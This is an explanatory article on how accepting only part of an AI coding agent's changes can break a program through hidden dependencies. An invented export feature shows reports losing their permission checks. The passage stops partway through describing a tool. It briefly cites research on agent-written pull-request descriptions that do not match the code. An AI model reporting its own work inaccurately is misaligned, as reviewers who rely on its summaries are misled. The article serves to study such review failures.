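# Hidden dependencies when people accept only part of an AI agent's work

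## How accepting part of an agent's work can break it

A coding agent is a tool that uses an AI language model to carry out programming tasks. It reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and tests the result. The person who set the task then reviews the changes, often keeping some and rejecting others. The agent built and tested its changes together, so keeping only some of them produces a different program, which in many cases nobody has run.

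Accepting only part of an agent's work can break a program because a change the reviewer kept may need something the reviewer rejected. Sometimes this is obvious, as when a kept line calls a function from a rejected file and the program won't build or crashes when it reaches that line. Other needs are harder to spot. A change has a *hidden dependency* when it needs another change, a state (such as the contents of a database) or an assumption, and nothing on the reviewer's screen shows this. Programmers ran into hidden dependencies long before agents existed, when they copied single changes from one version of a project to another, and most of the evidence comes from that older practice.

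### What an agent hands over

Suppose a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix some failing tests. A project's *test suite* is a collection of small programs that each run part of the project and compare the result with what its programmers expect. It catches only the faults that somebody wrote a test for. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent may run the suite, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the suite again. A single task can take dozens of these actions, including edits in several files that depend on one another.

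The reviewer usually sees the outcome as a *diff*, a comparison of two versions of a file. The GNU diff manual calls each group of differing lines between stretches of common lines a *hunk*. Where a hunk begins and ends depends only on where the changed lines are in the file, so edits that serve a single purpose can be spread over many hunks, and some of those hunks may also contain edits made for another purpose.

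Larger units come from Git, the program most software projects use to record their history. A *commit* is a single point in that history, saved with a short message. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states rather than changes, but people commonly use "a commit" to mean the difference between one state and the state before it. A *branch* is a separate line of development. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a *pull request* as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another, where collaborators can discuss them first. GitHub's own agent delivers its work as a pull request. It makes its changes on a branch, in a temporary environment where it can run tests, and writes the commit messages itself. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can open exactly one pull request per task.

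A *change unit* is the smallest piece of an agent's work that a reviewer accepts or rejects separately. It can be a hunk, file, commit or pull request, depending on the tool and the reviewer's habits.

Agents also write descriptions of what they did. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example pull request in which Claude Code wrote a structured summary of the intent and scope of its changes. Such a summary helps a reviewer judge the work as a whole, but it doesn't necessarily list which changes depend on which others.

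Agents also do more than edit files. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 logged sessions in which people worked with coding agents on public projects. More than 45% of the two million actions in those logs were shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. About 16% were edits to files or newly written files. Many commands only list or search files, but others can install a package, alter a database or contact a remote service. These leave *side effects*, which are changes beyond the ones the reviewer sees.

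### How acceptance becomes partial

Some code editors put the controls for accepting or rejecting an edit beside it. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that users of the Copilot agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can press Keep or Undo for an individual change, a file or everything at once. The documentation for Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming environment, lists the same three levels. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can revert a chunk or a file, or *stage* it (mark it for the next commit).

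Microsoft's VS Code tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* recommends accepting part of an agent's work. In its example, an agent makes ten changes to a file, nine of them correct, and the user is advised to "Keep the nine, undo the one, and move on." The advice is sound if the nine changes don't depend on the tenth, but the tutorial has no step for checking this before the user goes on to the next file.

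Some users want to accept even smaller pieces. In *Working with large AI diffs*, a discussion on the Cursor code editor's forum, one person asks for a way to accept selected lines within a single added block of several hundred lines. Another describes an agent's edit that spanned several functions, only some of which were acceptable. The workaround participants mention is editing the diff by hand.

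VS Code saves an agent's edits to disk before the user reviews them, so tests run during the review include every edit the user has not yet undone. If a programmer runs the tests and then presses Undo, the committed program differs from the one tested. Google's Antigravity editor works the same way. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, a user called ivan_terrible noticed that a commit includes the agent's edits whether or not anyone has pressed Accept, and asked what the button was for. In such a tool, only rejecting an edit changes the files, so edits that nobody has looked at are committed too.

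Programmers could split their own work in this way well before agents arrived. The command `git add --patch` shows the hunks of a file one at a time, and the user can accept, reject, split or rewrite each one. *Interactive Staging*, a chapter of the standard Git handbook, recommends the command for turning one messy set of edits into several focused commits. In *cherry-picking*, a programmer applies chosen whole commits to another version of the project without the commits around them. Programmers who split their own work may remember why one edit went with another, but a reviewer of an agent's work has to reconstruct that from the diff.

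Acceptance can also be partial across pull requests, when one builds on another and the project merges only one of them. Projects often reject whole pull requests. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects had closed 46.41% of 3,225 bug fixes from four agents without merging them. They then read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes, about half of which gave no clear reason. In 17.3% the pull request had closed automatically after a period of inactivity, and in 5.9% another one had replaced it. Reviewers had judged only 5.6% to be functionally incorrect or incomplete. So a pull request can be rejected without anyone finding a fault in it, and possibly without anyone checking whether other changes depend on it.

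Reviewers can also accept part of an agent's work by deleting or rewriting lines before committing or merging it. In the first months after Claude Code's release in February 2025, Watanabe and colleagues followed 567 pull requests that people had made with it. Projects merged 83.8% of them, and 45.1% of the merged ones were revised first. Revisions can add code as well as remove it, so 45.1% is an upper limit for partial acceptance through editing. In a sample of the merged pull requests, 39.9% of those made with Claude Code served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of those made without it. The most common combinations paired a feature, a fix or a restructuring with its tests. A reviewer who wants a bug fix but not the restructuring that comes with it has an obvious reason to accept only the fix.

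### An example with six changes

The following invented case is the example throughout. A company has a web application for reports. Its *request handlers* are functions that each answer one kind of request from a user's browser. Three of them deal with reports, and each begins with a permission check that blocks users who are not allowed to access the data. A programmer asks an agent to add a way to export reports, and the agent makes six changes.

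| Change | What it does | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Removes the permission checks from the three existing handlers | Keep |
| B | Adds one shared permission check in front of all handlers | Reject |
| C | Adds the export handler, which has no check of its own | Keep |
| D | Adds a database column that the export handler uses; the agent has already applied it to a shared development database | Keep |
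| E | Adds tests for export, which log in as an administrator | Keep |
| F | Tidies the logging code | Keep |

The agent's design is sound because one shared check replaces three copies of the same code and will protect any handler added later. The *base version* is the project before the agent's work, with three handlers and three checks. The *full version* includes all six of the agent's changes and has four handlers behind the shared check. The agent ran the test suite on the full version, and every test passed.

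The reviewer rejects only B, because the shared check would run before every request in the application, including many unrelated to reports, and that seems too broad for a task about export. The objection is fair, but it affects what the company will use, which is the *accepted version*, the base version with only the accepted changes applied. This version has four handlers and no permission check, so any user can read the reports through the three old handlers and export them through the new one.

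Neither the build nor the tests reveal the fault. The program builds because no line in the other five changes refers to the shared check by name. The tests in E pass because they log in as an administrator, who has permission for everything and gets the same result with or without the check. The older tests pass because they send only requests that should succeed. A test that logged in as an ordinary user and checked that the request was refused would expose the fault, but the project has none.

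A visibly removes permission checks, so a careful reader of the diff might have questioned it. But the reviewer decided to keep A while B was still on the screen and the removal made sense, and didn't change that decision after B was gone. The missing check in the export handler is harder to catch because the handler never had one, so the diff shows no deleted line.

The accepted version is also less safe than either the old program or the new one. The old program protected its three handlers and the new one protected all four, but the accepted version protects none. Accepting only some of an agent's changes can therefore be riskier than accepting or rejecting all of them.

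Rejecting other items on the same list would have had different effects. Rejecting C would have made the tests in E fail at once, because they call an export handler that would not exist. Rejecting F would only have left the log messages untidy. Rejecting D would have removed the description of the new column from the files but left the column itself in the development database.

### One tested version among many

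Each change unit is either accepted or left out, so *n* units allow 2<sup>n</sup> versions. The six changes in the example allow 64, including the base version (nothing accepted) and the full version (everything accepted). The agent has usually tested only the full version, or both of these if it began by running the tests on the untouched project.

Of the 64 versions the reviewer could put together by pressing Keep and Undo, 24, or three eighths, leave at least one handler unprotected. Change A removes the old handlers' protection, C adds the new handler, and B adds the shared check, so a version is unsafe whenever it includes A or C without B. Rejecting B leaves 32 combinations of the other five changes, and all but the eight that contain neither A nor C are unsafe. Yet among the six versions that reject exactly one change, only the one without B has this fault.

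Real sets of changes are larger. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 131 sets of changes by Claude Opus 4.6 and found a median of 21 hunks per set. A set of 21 hunks allows 2,097,152 versions, and testing them all would take almost four years at one minute per test run.

This number does not mean that most partial versions are broken, since many hunks are unrelated and reviewers do not choose at random. Nobody needs to run the tests two million times either, because the reviewer will use only one version, but nobody can tell which one until the reviewer has decided. Once the reviewer presses Undo for the first time, the code is no longer the version that passed the agent's tests.

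### How much agent code people discard

SWE-chat gives an idea of how often people commit something other than the agent's full version. Its sessions come from 707 public repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history) whose developers installed a logging tool from the company Entire. For each commit, Baumann and colleagues replayed the agent's file edits in order, labelled every line as already present or written by the agent, and then compared the result with what the developer committed.

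Of all the lines that agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit and people deleted 29.8%. The agents themselves overwrote 8.1%, typically after a user objected and asked for another attempt, and people overwrote the small remainder by hand. The lines that agents overwrote were gone before people made their final choice. Excluding those, people committed 65.4% of the agents' lines unchanged.

The share of all the agent's lines that survived was 65.0% when the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code and 55.9% when person and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues do not interpret this gap as a difference in quality, because people who leave nearly everything to the agent may also check its work less closely.

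The survival rate of agent code rose from 44.3% in the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, to 59.4% in the September 2026 release. Between these releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Better agents may explain part of the higher survival rate, but the people and tools in the sample also changed.

The sample is also self-selected. Its developers work in public, adopted a new tool early and chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. It includes no private company code. The survival figures cover only the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match to commits without ambiguity. These figures are probably too high, because logs reach the dataset only through a commit, which excludes sessions in which the user threw everything away. They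 could also be too low, because a line that a developer moved to another file counts as deleted, but this seems to matter little. Of 100 deletions that Baumann and colleagues checked by hand, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

These figures don't measure how often people deleted code that the remaining code depended on. A developer can discard hundreds of lines without harm by removing a complete feature that nothing else uses. In the export example, the shared permission check might be only 12 of the 400 lines. Rejecting it would leave all four handlers without a permission check, but the survival rate would still be 97%, well above the average in SWE-chat.

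## What one change can need from another

Change *x* depends on change *y* if the program meets some requirement with both changes but fails it with *x* and without *y*, when everything else stays the same. In the export example, one requirement is that only users with permission can read a report. The program meets this requirement with both A and B, because the shared check replaces the checks that A removes. It fails with A alone, so A depends on B. B doesn't depend on A, because if the company kept the shared check and the three old ones, each request would pass through two checks, which wastes a little time but does no harm.

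Dependence is defined relative to a requirement, so nobody can say whether one change depends on another until someone specifies what the program has to do. A depends on B for keeping reports private, but not for building the program or passing the project's tests. A reviewer who checks only that the accepted version builds has checked one requirement out of many.

Some requirements need careful wording. The requirement "users can export reports" would make rejecting the whole feature look like a fault, because the base version has no export and so fails it. "If there is an export handler, it works" is better, because a version without a handler also meets it. A version with the handler, C, but without the new database column, D, fails it, so C depends on D.

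The order in which an agent made its changes is a poor guide to which ones depend on others. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, rearranged the histories of real projects to build a test for coding agents. They point out that developers may commit a change before the one it logically requires, and that a plain sequence of commits also suggests dependencies between unrelated changes.

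### From visible to hidden dependencies

Dependencies range from those in the text of the files, which are the easiest for a reviewer to notice, to those in the reasons for believing that the program works, which are the hardest. The first three kinds below (textual, compilation and run-time) correspond to the hunk, compilation and functional dependencies in *Semantic Slicing of Software Version Histories* by Li, Zhu and colleagues.

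A *textual dependency* concerns the position of lines in a file. Git uses the lines around a hunk to find where it belongs. Suppose B had added a line to the application's settings and C had added another directly below it. A programmer who cherry-picks C without B can get a conflict, because the neighbouring line is missing. The conflict is hard to miss, but it doesn't show that C uses anything from B, since the two settings may be unrelated. Changes in different files can also depend on each other without causing a conflict.

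E has a *compilation dependency* on C because E's tests call the export handler by name, and C defines that handler. If someone accepts E without C in a language with a compiler, the build fails with an error that names the missing function. A Python or JavaScript program usually starts anyway and fails when it reaches the call.

If one change has a *run-time dependency* on another and a reviewer accepts only the first, the program builds and every name in it exists, but it does the wrong thing. Mismatches in how functions report failure can cause this. Wu (2026) notes in *AssumptionMiner* that a function can respond to bad input by returning False or by raising an error, and the difference matters as soon as other code inspects the result. Suppose an agent changes a function to raise an error instead of returning False, and rewrites the code that calls it to match. If a reviewer accepts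 the new calling code but rejects the new function, the program ignores the False and treats bad input as good.

C has a *state dependency* on D, because the export handler reads a database column that D adds. The agent had already added the column to the shared development database, but not to the customers' database. Rejecting D would therefore have made the export fail for customers while it still worked for the company's programmers, even though both groups would have been running identical files.

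An *assumption* is something a change relies on without checking. The export handler has no permission check because the agent wrote it to run behind the one in B, but no line of C mentions B. Wu calls an assumption in generated code implicit if the user's request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but changed the program's behavior. The code for Wu's 180 programming tasks contained an average of 3.8 implicit assumptions per task, and never fewer than two. Wu chose ambiguous requests, so ordinary tasks may involve fewer.

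Even short code can contain such assumptions. In one of Wu's examples, the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model's seven-line answer returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers. Suppose a second change uses those positions to look up names in another list. If the reviewer replaces the seven lines with a function that returns the numbers, the second change still receives two whole numbers and may look up the wrong names without raising an error.

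A dependency of *evidence* is the hardest kind to notice. A test result, commit message or summary describes one version of the program and may be false of another. If the agent described A as removing redundant permission checks, that was accurate for the full version, but nothing makes those checks redundant in the accepted version. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines agents' descriptions that don't match the code. Rejecting part of the work can create the same mismatch, even if the description was correct when the agent wrote it.

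Tests of a later change can also pass when something it builds on is unfinished. In *WEAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined related pull requests into larger tasks for coding agents and scored partial solutions in two ways. The first score was the share of tests that passed. The second capped the credit for each pull request at the credit for the least complete one it depended on. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the first score was 10.5 percentage points higher on average, a difference they call *phantom credit*.

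Strictly speaking, a passing test of this sort shows that the behaviour it examines doesn't need the unfinished part. Some of the dependencies may also be spurious, since WEAVE infers them from code that two pull requests both touch. Only 38% of its 50 highest-ranked links matched a dependency that experts had identified. But when Li, Xu and colleagues shuffled the dependencies at random, the gap fell below two points, so it probably isn't just noise. The tests in E would make the accepted version look better tested than it is. They pass without B, so the reviewer can't use them to tell whether the export is safe without it.

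### Strong and weak dependencies

Losing something that a change depends on isn't always serious. Deng and colleagues call a dependency *strong* if later work fails to build or fails its tests without the earlier work, and *weak* if some function degrades but basic operation continues. E depends strongly on C. If the agent had also added a cache of finished exports, so that the program didn't have to produce the same file twice, the export would depend weakly on the cache. A reviewer could reasonably reject the cache, because the export would be slower without it but otherwise unchanged.

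A's dependency on B fits neither description. The accepted version builds and passes its tests, but it exposes every report, which is more than a mild loss of function. Deng and colleagues relied on builds and tests because they needed tasks that a computer could run and score. A reviewer needs a broader standard. A dependency is strong if the program fails a requirement without the other change, and weak if it still meets every requirement but works less well. By this standard, both A and C depend strongly on B. The dependency on the cache would also become strong if the company had promised customers every export within two seconds.

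### Closed subsets

Once somebody has listed the dependencies, checking a choice of changes takes no knowledge of programming. The list for the export example is short:

- A needs B.
- C needs B and D.
- E needs C.
- B, D and F need nothing.

A *closed subset* is a set of accepted changes that contains everything its members need. Needs can form chains, so a closed subset that contains E must also contain C, and therefore B and D.

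Of the 64 possible subsets, 20 are closed. If the reviewer accepts B, then A and F are each optional, which gives four combinations. C, D and E can appear in four ways: none of them, D alone, D with C, or all three. Together, these choices give 16 closed subsets. If the reviewer rejects B, they must also reject A and C, and therefore E. D and F remain optional, which adds four more.

The reviewer's choice of A, C, D, E and F is not one of the 20 closed subsets. Of the 44 subsets that aren't closed, 24 leave at least one handler unprotected. The other 20 keep the reports private, but each contains an export handler without its column or tests for a handler that doesn't exist.

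The reviewer can turn such a choice into a closed subset mechanically in two ways. One is to add whatever is missing, which here means restoring B. The other is to drop whatever depends on a missing change, which means dropping A and C, and then E. The reviewer can also have the code edited, by dropping A, so that the old handlers keep their checks, and asking for a permission check inside the export handler, so that it no longer needs B.

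| Repair | Changes in the version to be used | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore B | All six | The shared check runs before every request, which was the reviewer's objection |
| Drop A, C and E | D and F | There is no export, and nothing uses the new column |
| Drop A and give C its own check | D, E, F and a revised C | Somebody has to write new code, and the same check now exists in four places |

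Restoring B is the only repair that leads to a version the agent has already tested. Giving C its own check seems best here, because it delivers the export and respects the reviewer's objection. It requires a few lines of code and a new test confirming that an ordinary user can't export a report.

All of this requires a complete list of dependencies. If the reviewer had listed only the dependency a compiler can detect, that E needs C, 48 of the 64 subsets would count as closed, including the one that exposes every report.

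### Where a simple list fails

Some changes need at least one of two others. Suppose the agent had made a seventh change, G, which puts a permission check in front of the report handlers only. A would then need either B or G. A simple list of requirements can't express this, because listing both forbids the safe combination of A and B, while listing neither allows A alone. Removing changes one at a time from the full version doesn't reveal the problem, because G protects the reports when B is missing and B protects them when G is missing. The mechanical repair also no longer has a single answer, since a reviewer who had kept only A could add either B or G.

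Other changes conflict with each other. Suppose a user asks an agent to show report times in the reader's time zone, and the agent converts the times in the database query. The user asks for another attempt, and the agent converts them on the web page instead. A reviewer who keeps parts of both attempts may end up with code that converts the times twice. Each change is correct alone and neither needs the other, so a list of what each change needs would allow the combination.

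Some pairs of changes work only together. Deng and colleagues built one of their tasks from go-zero, a project that upgraded the library it uses to communicate with the Redis database. The new version of the library is imported under a different name and has a different way of attaching monitoring functions, so the code doesn't compile if only the library or only the monitoring code is updated. The closed-subset rule can handle such a pair if each change is listed as needing the other. But a reviewer who accepts one change at a time and tests after each step will always pass through a broken version. Deng and colleagues treat the whole upgrade as a single unit, which is also the simplest solution for a reviewer.

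Under a more exact rule, each change has a list of the minimal sets of other changes that would meet its needs. For A, either B or G alone is enough. A second list contains the combinations that must never occur. The reviewer can accept a version if it includes at least one complete set from the list for every change in it and none of the forbidden combinations.

### What a change assumes and what it guarantees

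*Assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method from computer science, describes each component of a system with a two-part contract. The assumption states what the component needs from its surroundings, and the guarantee states what the component will do if those needs are met. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that another service provides valid information about what the agent may refund, and the guarantee is that no refund exceeds the authorised limit. If the service provides the wrong limit, the agent can pay out too much without violating its contract.

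The contract of C's export handler assumes that every request comes from a user with permission, and guarantees that the handler will return the requested report as a file. B guarantees that this assumption is true. If the reviewer rejects B, C still fulfils its contract, so a reviewer who reads only C will find no mistake. The mistake is that nothing in the accepted version makes C's assumption true. Less obviously, A adds an assumption about who is calling to the contracts of the old handlers, which didn't need one before because they checked permission themselves. Their guarantees stay the same.

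A reviewer can use the method without special software by writing down what each accepted change assumes, then looking for the part of the accepted version that guarantees it. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes an automated form, which attaches a contract to each function of a program and checks the contracts along the chain of function calls. It combines AI agents with a *bounded model checker*, a tool that examines a program's possible executions up to a fixed limit. It found confirmed defects in heavily tested code, some of them in real device drivers.

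Contracts also help when conditions change. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), in which each contract comes with a proof, gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. A developer can start from that condition and find every contract whose proof uses it. A reviewer who rejects B would have to search in the same way for everything that relied on the shared check. Some checks still depend on which components are combined, so a new combination can require new checks even if each component already has a proof.

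The main difficulty is that most software has no contracts stating what one part of the code assumes about another. Somebody would have to write down, for example, that the export handler assumes a permission check, and the best time to do so is when the agent decides to leave the check out.

### Keeping a record of reasons

Researchers in artificial intelligence faced a similar problem in the 1970s. When a premise in a reasoning program turned out to be false, the program had to find the conclusions that relied on it. A *truth maintenance system*, such as the one Jon Doyle described in 1979, records the reasons for each belief. When the program drops a belief, the system finds the beliefs that depended on it and withdraws those that have no other support.

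In the export example, such a record might contain the belief that a shared check protects all handlers, which depends on B. The beliefs that the old checks are unnecessary and that the export handler needs no check of its own would both depend on that first belief. If the reviewer rejects B, all three beliefs lose their support, and the reviewer knows to look at A and C again. In Doyle's system, a belief can also depend on the absence of another. The belief that the old handlers need their own checks could hold as long as there is no shared check, so it would return if the reviewer rejected B.

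Doyle's system works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time, and switching to another is laborious. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that can handle many sets at once. It labels each statement with the smallest sets of assumptions under which the statement holds, and it lists *nogoods*, which are sets of assumptions that cannot all hold together. The labels record alternatives and the nogoods record forbidden combinations, both of which a simple list of needs lacks. The design suits a reviewer, who could end up with any of the 64 versions.

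Take the statement that nobody can read a report without permission. In the export example, its label would contain three sets of assumptions:

- The shared check exists.
- The old checks exist, and the export handler has its own check.
- The old checks exist, and there is no export handler.

These correspond to the three repairs in the table. A reviewer who insists on rejecting B can see from the label that the old checks must stay and that the export handler must either get a check or be removed. Some recent systems use part of this design. *AutoResearch* (2026), which automates research work with several agents, stores the alternative sets of evidence that would support each claim, but it does not store nogoods.

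AI agents can make far fewer errors when their memory records the reasons for a result, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. In their simulated histories, an agent checks that an item, such as a software library, is fit for publication and remembers the result. Many sessions later, the user mentions that a signing key has been revoked but doesn't mention the library, which relies on that key indirectly. Agents whose memory held only separate facts published 62% of the items that had become unfit because of a dependency. Wang and colleagues also tested a memory called Tether, which stores each result with the exact versions it depends on. If one of those versions fails, Tether presents the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of the unfit items.

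The reviewer's decision to keep A was a similar kind of result, because it depended on B. A review tool that had recorded this dependency could have marked A as undecided again when the reviewer pressed Undo on B. A cruder tool could reopen every earlier decision after any rejection. Wang and colleagues tried the equivalent for memory, discarding all stored results after any failure. This was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks, which would be little extra work for a set of six changes.

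Reasons are harder to get from a coding agent. In de Kleer's design, the problem-solving program reports every inference to the truth maintenance system, whereas a coding agent typically delivers a diff and a description. *Lore* (2026) uses the term "decision shadow" for what a commit leaves out, such as the constraints on a decision and the alternatives that the developer or agent rejected. People also leave out reasons. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) covers 63 commits from five projects. Only 16.3% of the sentences that explained why a change was needed were in commit messages, and most of the others were in discussions elsewhere. Explicit links between changes are also rare. Experts working with Li, Xu and colleagues identified 219 dependencies between pull requests, and explicit references covered only 12.8% of them.

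Reconstructing reasons later is possible but unreliable. *PACMI* (2026), a truth maintenance system for the memories of AI agents, uses a language model to infer from ordinary text which memories new evidence affects. Tether did much worse when the simulated users stated what an item relied on in one session and the check happened in another. Its agents then published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the unfit items.

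Wu tried to recover assumptions by asking language models to list every decision in a piece of code that the request hadn't required. The best set-up with open-source models had an F1 score of 0.66 when each entry had to identify the right decision. A perfect list scores 1, and every missing or wrong entry lowers the score. Only 3% of the tasks involved an assumption about security, so this score is a weak guide to how often a model would notice that C assumes a permission check. Wu's tool also links each assumption only to the code it shapes, so a reviewer would still have to work out that B makes C's assumption true.

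In a record of dependencies between changes, omitting a real dependency is worse than listing one that doesn't exist. A false entry makes the reviewer check something unnecessarily. When a real dependency is missing, the reviewer gets no warning that the reason for keeping a change has gone, so the earlier decision to keep it stands.

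## Dividing the work into pieces that can be accepted alone

A reviewer can break a dependency only by accepting one change unit and rejecting another. If the agent in the export example had delivered A and B as a single unit, the reviewer could not have accepted the removal of the old permission checks while rejecting the shared check that replaces them. So the agent, tool or reviewer that divides the work also determines which dependencies the reviewer can break.

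### Small units and large ones

Small units are easier to judge because the reviewer has fewer lines to understand. But dividing the work into more units creates more chances for the reviewer to accept a change without something it depends on. Large units reduce that risk, but they can force the reviewer to accept or reject unrelated changes together.

In the export example, A removes a check from each of three handlers, so a reviewer who works hunk by hunk would probably see it as three units.

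| Division of the work | Possible versions | Versions with an unprotected handler |
|---|---|---|
| The six changes, with A split into three hunks | 256 | 120 (47%) |
| The six changes | 64 | 24 (38%) |
| Three purposes | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Everything in one unit | 2 | 0 |

The three purposes are moving the permission checks (A and B), adding the export (C, D and E) and tidying the logging (F). This division keeps the old handlers safe whatever the reviewer accepts, because they either keep their own checks or get the shared one. But C needs B even though they serve different purposes, so a reviewer who accepts the export and rejects the new permission system leaves the export handler open to everyone.

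For units to be safe in every combination, each change must be in the same unit as everything it needs. In the example, this joins A, B, C, D and E, and only F stays separate. The reviewer then has four sound versions to choose from, but can't reject the shared check without losing the export. The closed-subset rule allows 20 versions, so this grouping removes most of the reviewer's choices. A compromise is to keep the units small but fix the order in which the reviewer may accept them.

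Units can also be too small. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2015) points out that a programmer who selects single lines might commit the beginning of a function but not its end. It also describes what happens when somebody changes the same line twice for two different purposes: the diff contains only the last version. No selection of lines can then recover the first edit without the second. Agents often revise their own code during a task, so their diffs can have the same problem.

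### How programs untangle changes

*Untangling* means dividing a mixed set of changes into groups that each serve one purpose. Researchers worked on it long before coding agents existed, because people mix purposes too. Herzig and Zeller (*The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, 2013) classified more than 7,000 sets of changes from five Java projects by hand. Up to 15% of a project's bug fixes also contained changes made for another purpose. Tao and Kim (*Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, 2015) found mixed purposes in 17% of 453 changes from four projects.

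Herzig and Zeller explain that no algorithm can correctly tell in every case whether two changes are unrelated, which makes the problem undecidable in general. All methods for untangling changes therefore rely on clues.

The simplest clue to which changes belong together is their location. A program can treat each file or each hunk as a group without any information about the programming language. But a function and the code that calls it are usually in different hunks and often in different files, so this method can separate changes that depend on each other.

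Herzig and Zeller combined several clues. Their program looks at pairs of changes and calculates a score from each of a number of "confidence voters". According to the description by Dias and colleagues, these include:

- how many lines separate the two changes, if they are in the same file
- how close together their files are in the project's folder structure
- how similarly the two changes affect which functions call which
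- how often programmers have committed the two files together in the past
- whether both changes read or write the same variable.

The program adds up the votes for each pair of changes into a single score, then divides the changes into groups so that pairs with high scores end up together. It needs the number of groups as an input, and a reviewer of an agent's work normally doesn't know that number in advance.

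Dias and colleagues removed this requirement. Their program starts with every change in its own group and repeatedly merges the pair of groups with the highest score until no pair scores above a threshold. It also uses a record of when the programmer made each edit. The most useful clues were the time between two edits, the number of other edits between them, and whether both edits changed the same class (a block of code that combines data with the functions that use it). When seven developers used the tool for two weeks, its median success rate was 91% and its average was 75%. Agents' logs contain the same timing information, and edits made within seconds of each other may well share a purpose.

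Other methods analyse the code itself. A *program dependence graph* has a node for each statement and an edge between two statements when one uses a value the other produces or decides whether the other runs. Muylaert and De Roover's *Untangling Composite Commits Using Program Slicing* groups changes that lie on the same *slice*, a path of dependencies through the graph. Tao and Kim also used slices, but put formatting changes in a separate group and linked edits that follow the same pattern, such as adding the same call to five functions. Changes connected by a chain of links became one group. For 54 of 78 mixed changes, the groups were identical to those three people had agreed on.

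A dependence graph can link unrelated changes. *ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a project that manages user accounts. One edit changes the type of a variable to stop a compiler warning, and another corrects a mistyped function name. Both involve the same variable, so a graph method treats them as one change.

The graph can also fail to link changes that belong together. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a commit that renames an index, a searchable collection of documents, in a test. The test creates the index, searches it and deletes it, and each of the three statements spells out the name. No data passes between the statements, so the graph has no edge between them. A reviewer who accepted the new name in the first statement but not in the last would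 end up with a test that tries to delete an index it never created. In two C# projects, Hou and colleagues found related changes with no such edge between them in 71% and 62% of the commits they sampled.

This gap is the main reason for using language models, which can recognise a common purpose from names and wording. ColaUntangle, Hou and colleagues' tool, divides the task among three agents. The first receives the changed statements and the dependencies between them. The second also receives the code next to each change and looks for similar wording, a common purpose or purely cosmetic edits. Each proposes a grouping, and the third agent combines the two proposals. The first two can then object, for at most three rounds. Their first proposals differed in almost half of the commits. ColaUntangle put 72% of the changed statements in the C# test set into the right group, and 69% in the Java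 set. Without the discussion between agents, the figure for both sets combined fell from 71% to 59%.

Atomizer, the tool by Zhu and colleagues, focuses on why code was changed. It first cuts the changes into small connected parts, each with the unchanged lines that a reader needs to understand it. A language model then describes what changed in each part, how this affects the program and why a programmer would have wanted it. A second agent groups parts of the same kind, such as bug fixes or new features, if their purposes match. A third looks for the main purpose of each group and sends back any part that doesn't fit. Atomizer grouped 57% of the changed statements in the C# set correctly, and between 62% and 65% in two small sets of real commits that experts had annotated.

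Both tools aim to separate work by purpose, so a perfect one would put B and C in different groups. The better the tool works, the more reliably it lets the reviewer accept the export without its protection.

### What agreement with the original commits measures

To score an untangling tool, researchers need a correct answer to compare its output with. They usually merge several separate commits from a project's history into one artificial commit, then count how many changes the tool assigns to the right original commit. The figures above for ColaUntangle and Atomizer come from this procedure, except for those from the expert-annotated commits.

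Even a perfect score would not show that a piece works alone, because each commit in the original history could use anything earlier commits had added. Suppose a project added a shared permission check and, a week later, an export handler with no check of its own. If a tool recovered both commits exactly, only the permission check would be safe to accept alone.

The score also counts all mistakes equally. In an illustration by Herzig and Zeller, a tool puts two of nine changes in the wrong group and so scores 78%. The mistake does no harm if both changes are comments, but if one is a function that the rest of its group calls, the whole group may crash. Jiang and colleagues add that these scores ignore order, so a tool gets the same score whether it puts a module before or after the code that loads it. The original commits are also only one of several reasonable ways to divide the work.

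Some published scores also look better than they are because they use a second common measure, which counts unchanged statements as well as changed ones. A tool gets nearly all the unchanged statements right automatically. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a commit has 95 unchanged statements and five changed ones. A tool that places only three of the five correctly scores 60% on the changed statements but 98% overall.

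### Dividing the work so that every step runs

In a study published in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues examined changes made by Claude Opus 4.6. Their tool, RucTangle, divides a *patch* (a set of changes to a project) into an ordered series of commits and checks that the project still runs after each one.

Some edits work only if they are accepted together. For example, a program might keep a dictionary of storage systems, or backends, and name the default one in a separate setting. At first, the dictionary's only entry and the default are both "local". One edit replaces the dictionary entry with "sqlite", and another changes the default to "sqlite". The program looks up the default as soon as it loads, so it crashes if only one edit has been applied, because the default is missing from the dictionary. This happens whichever edit is applied first, so the two have to form one unit. An edit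 to the logging level in the same patch can remain separate.

RucTangle works as follows:

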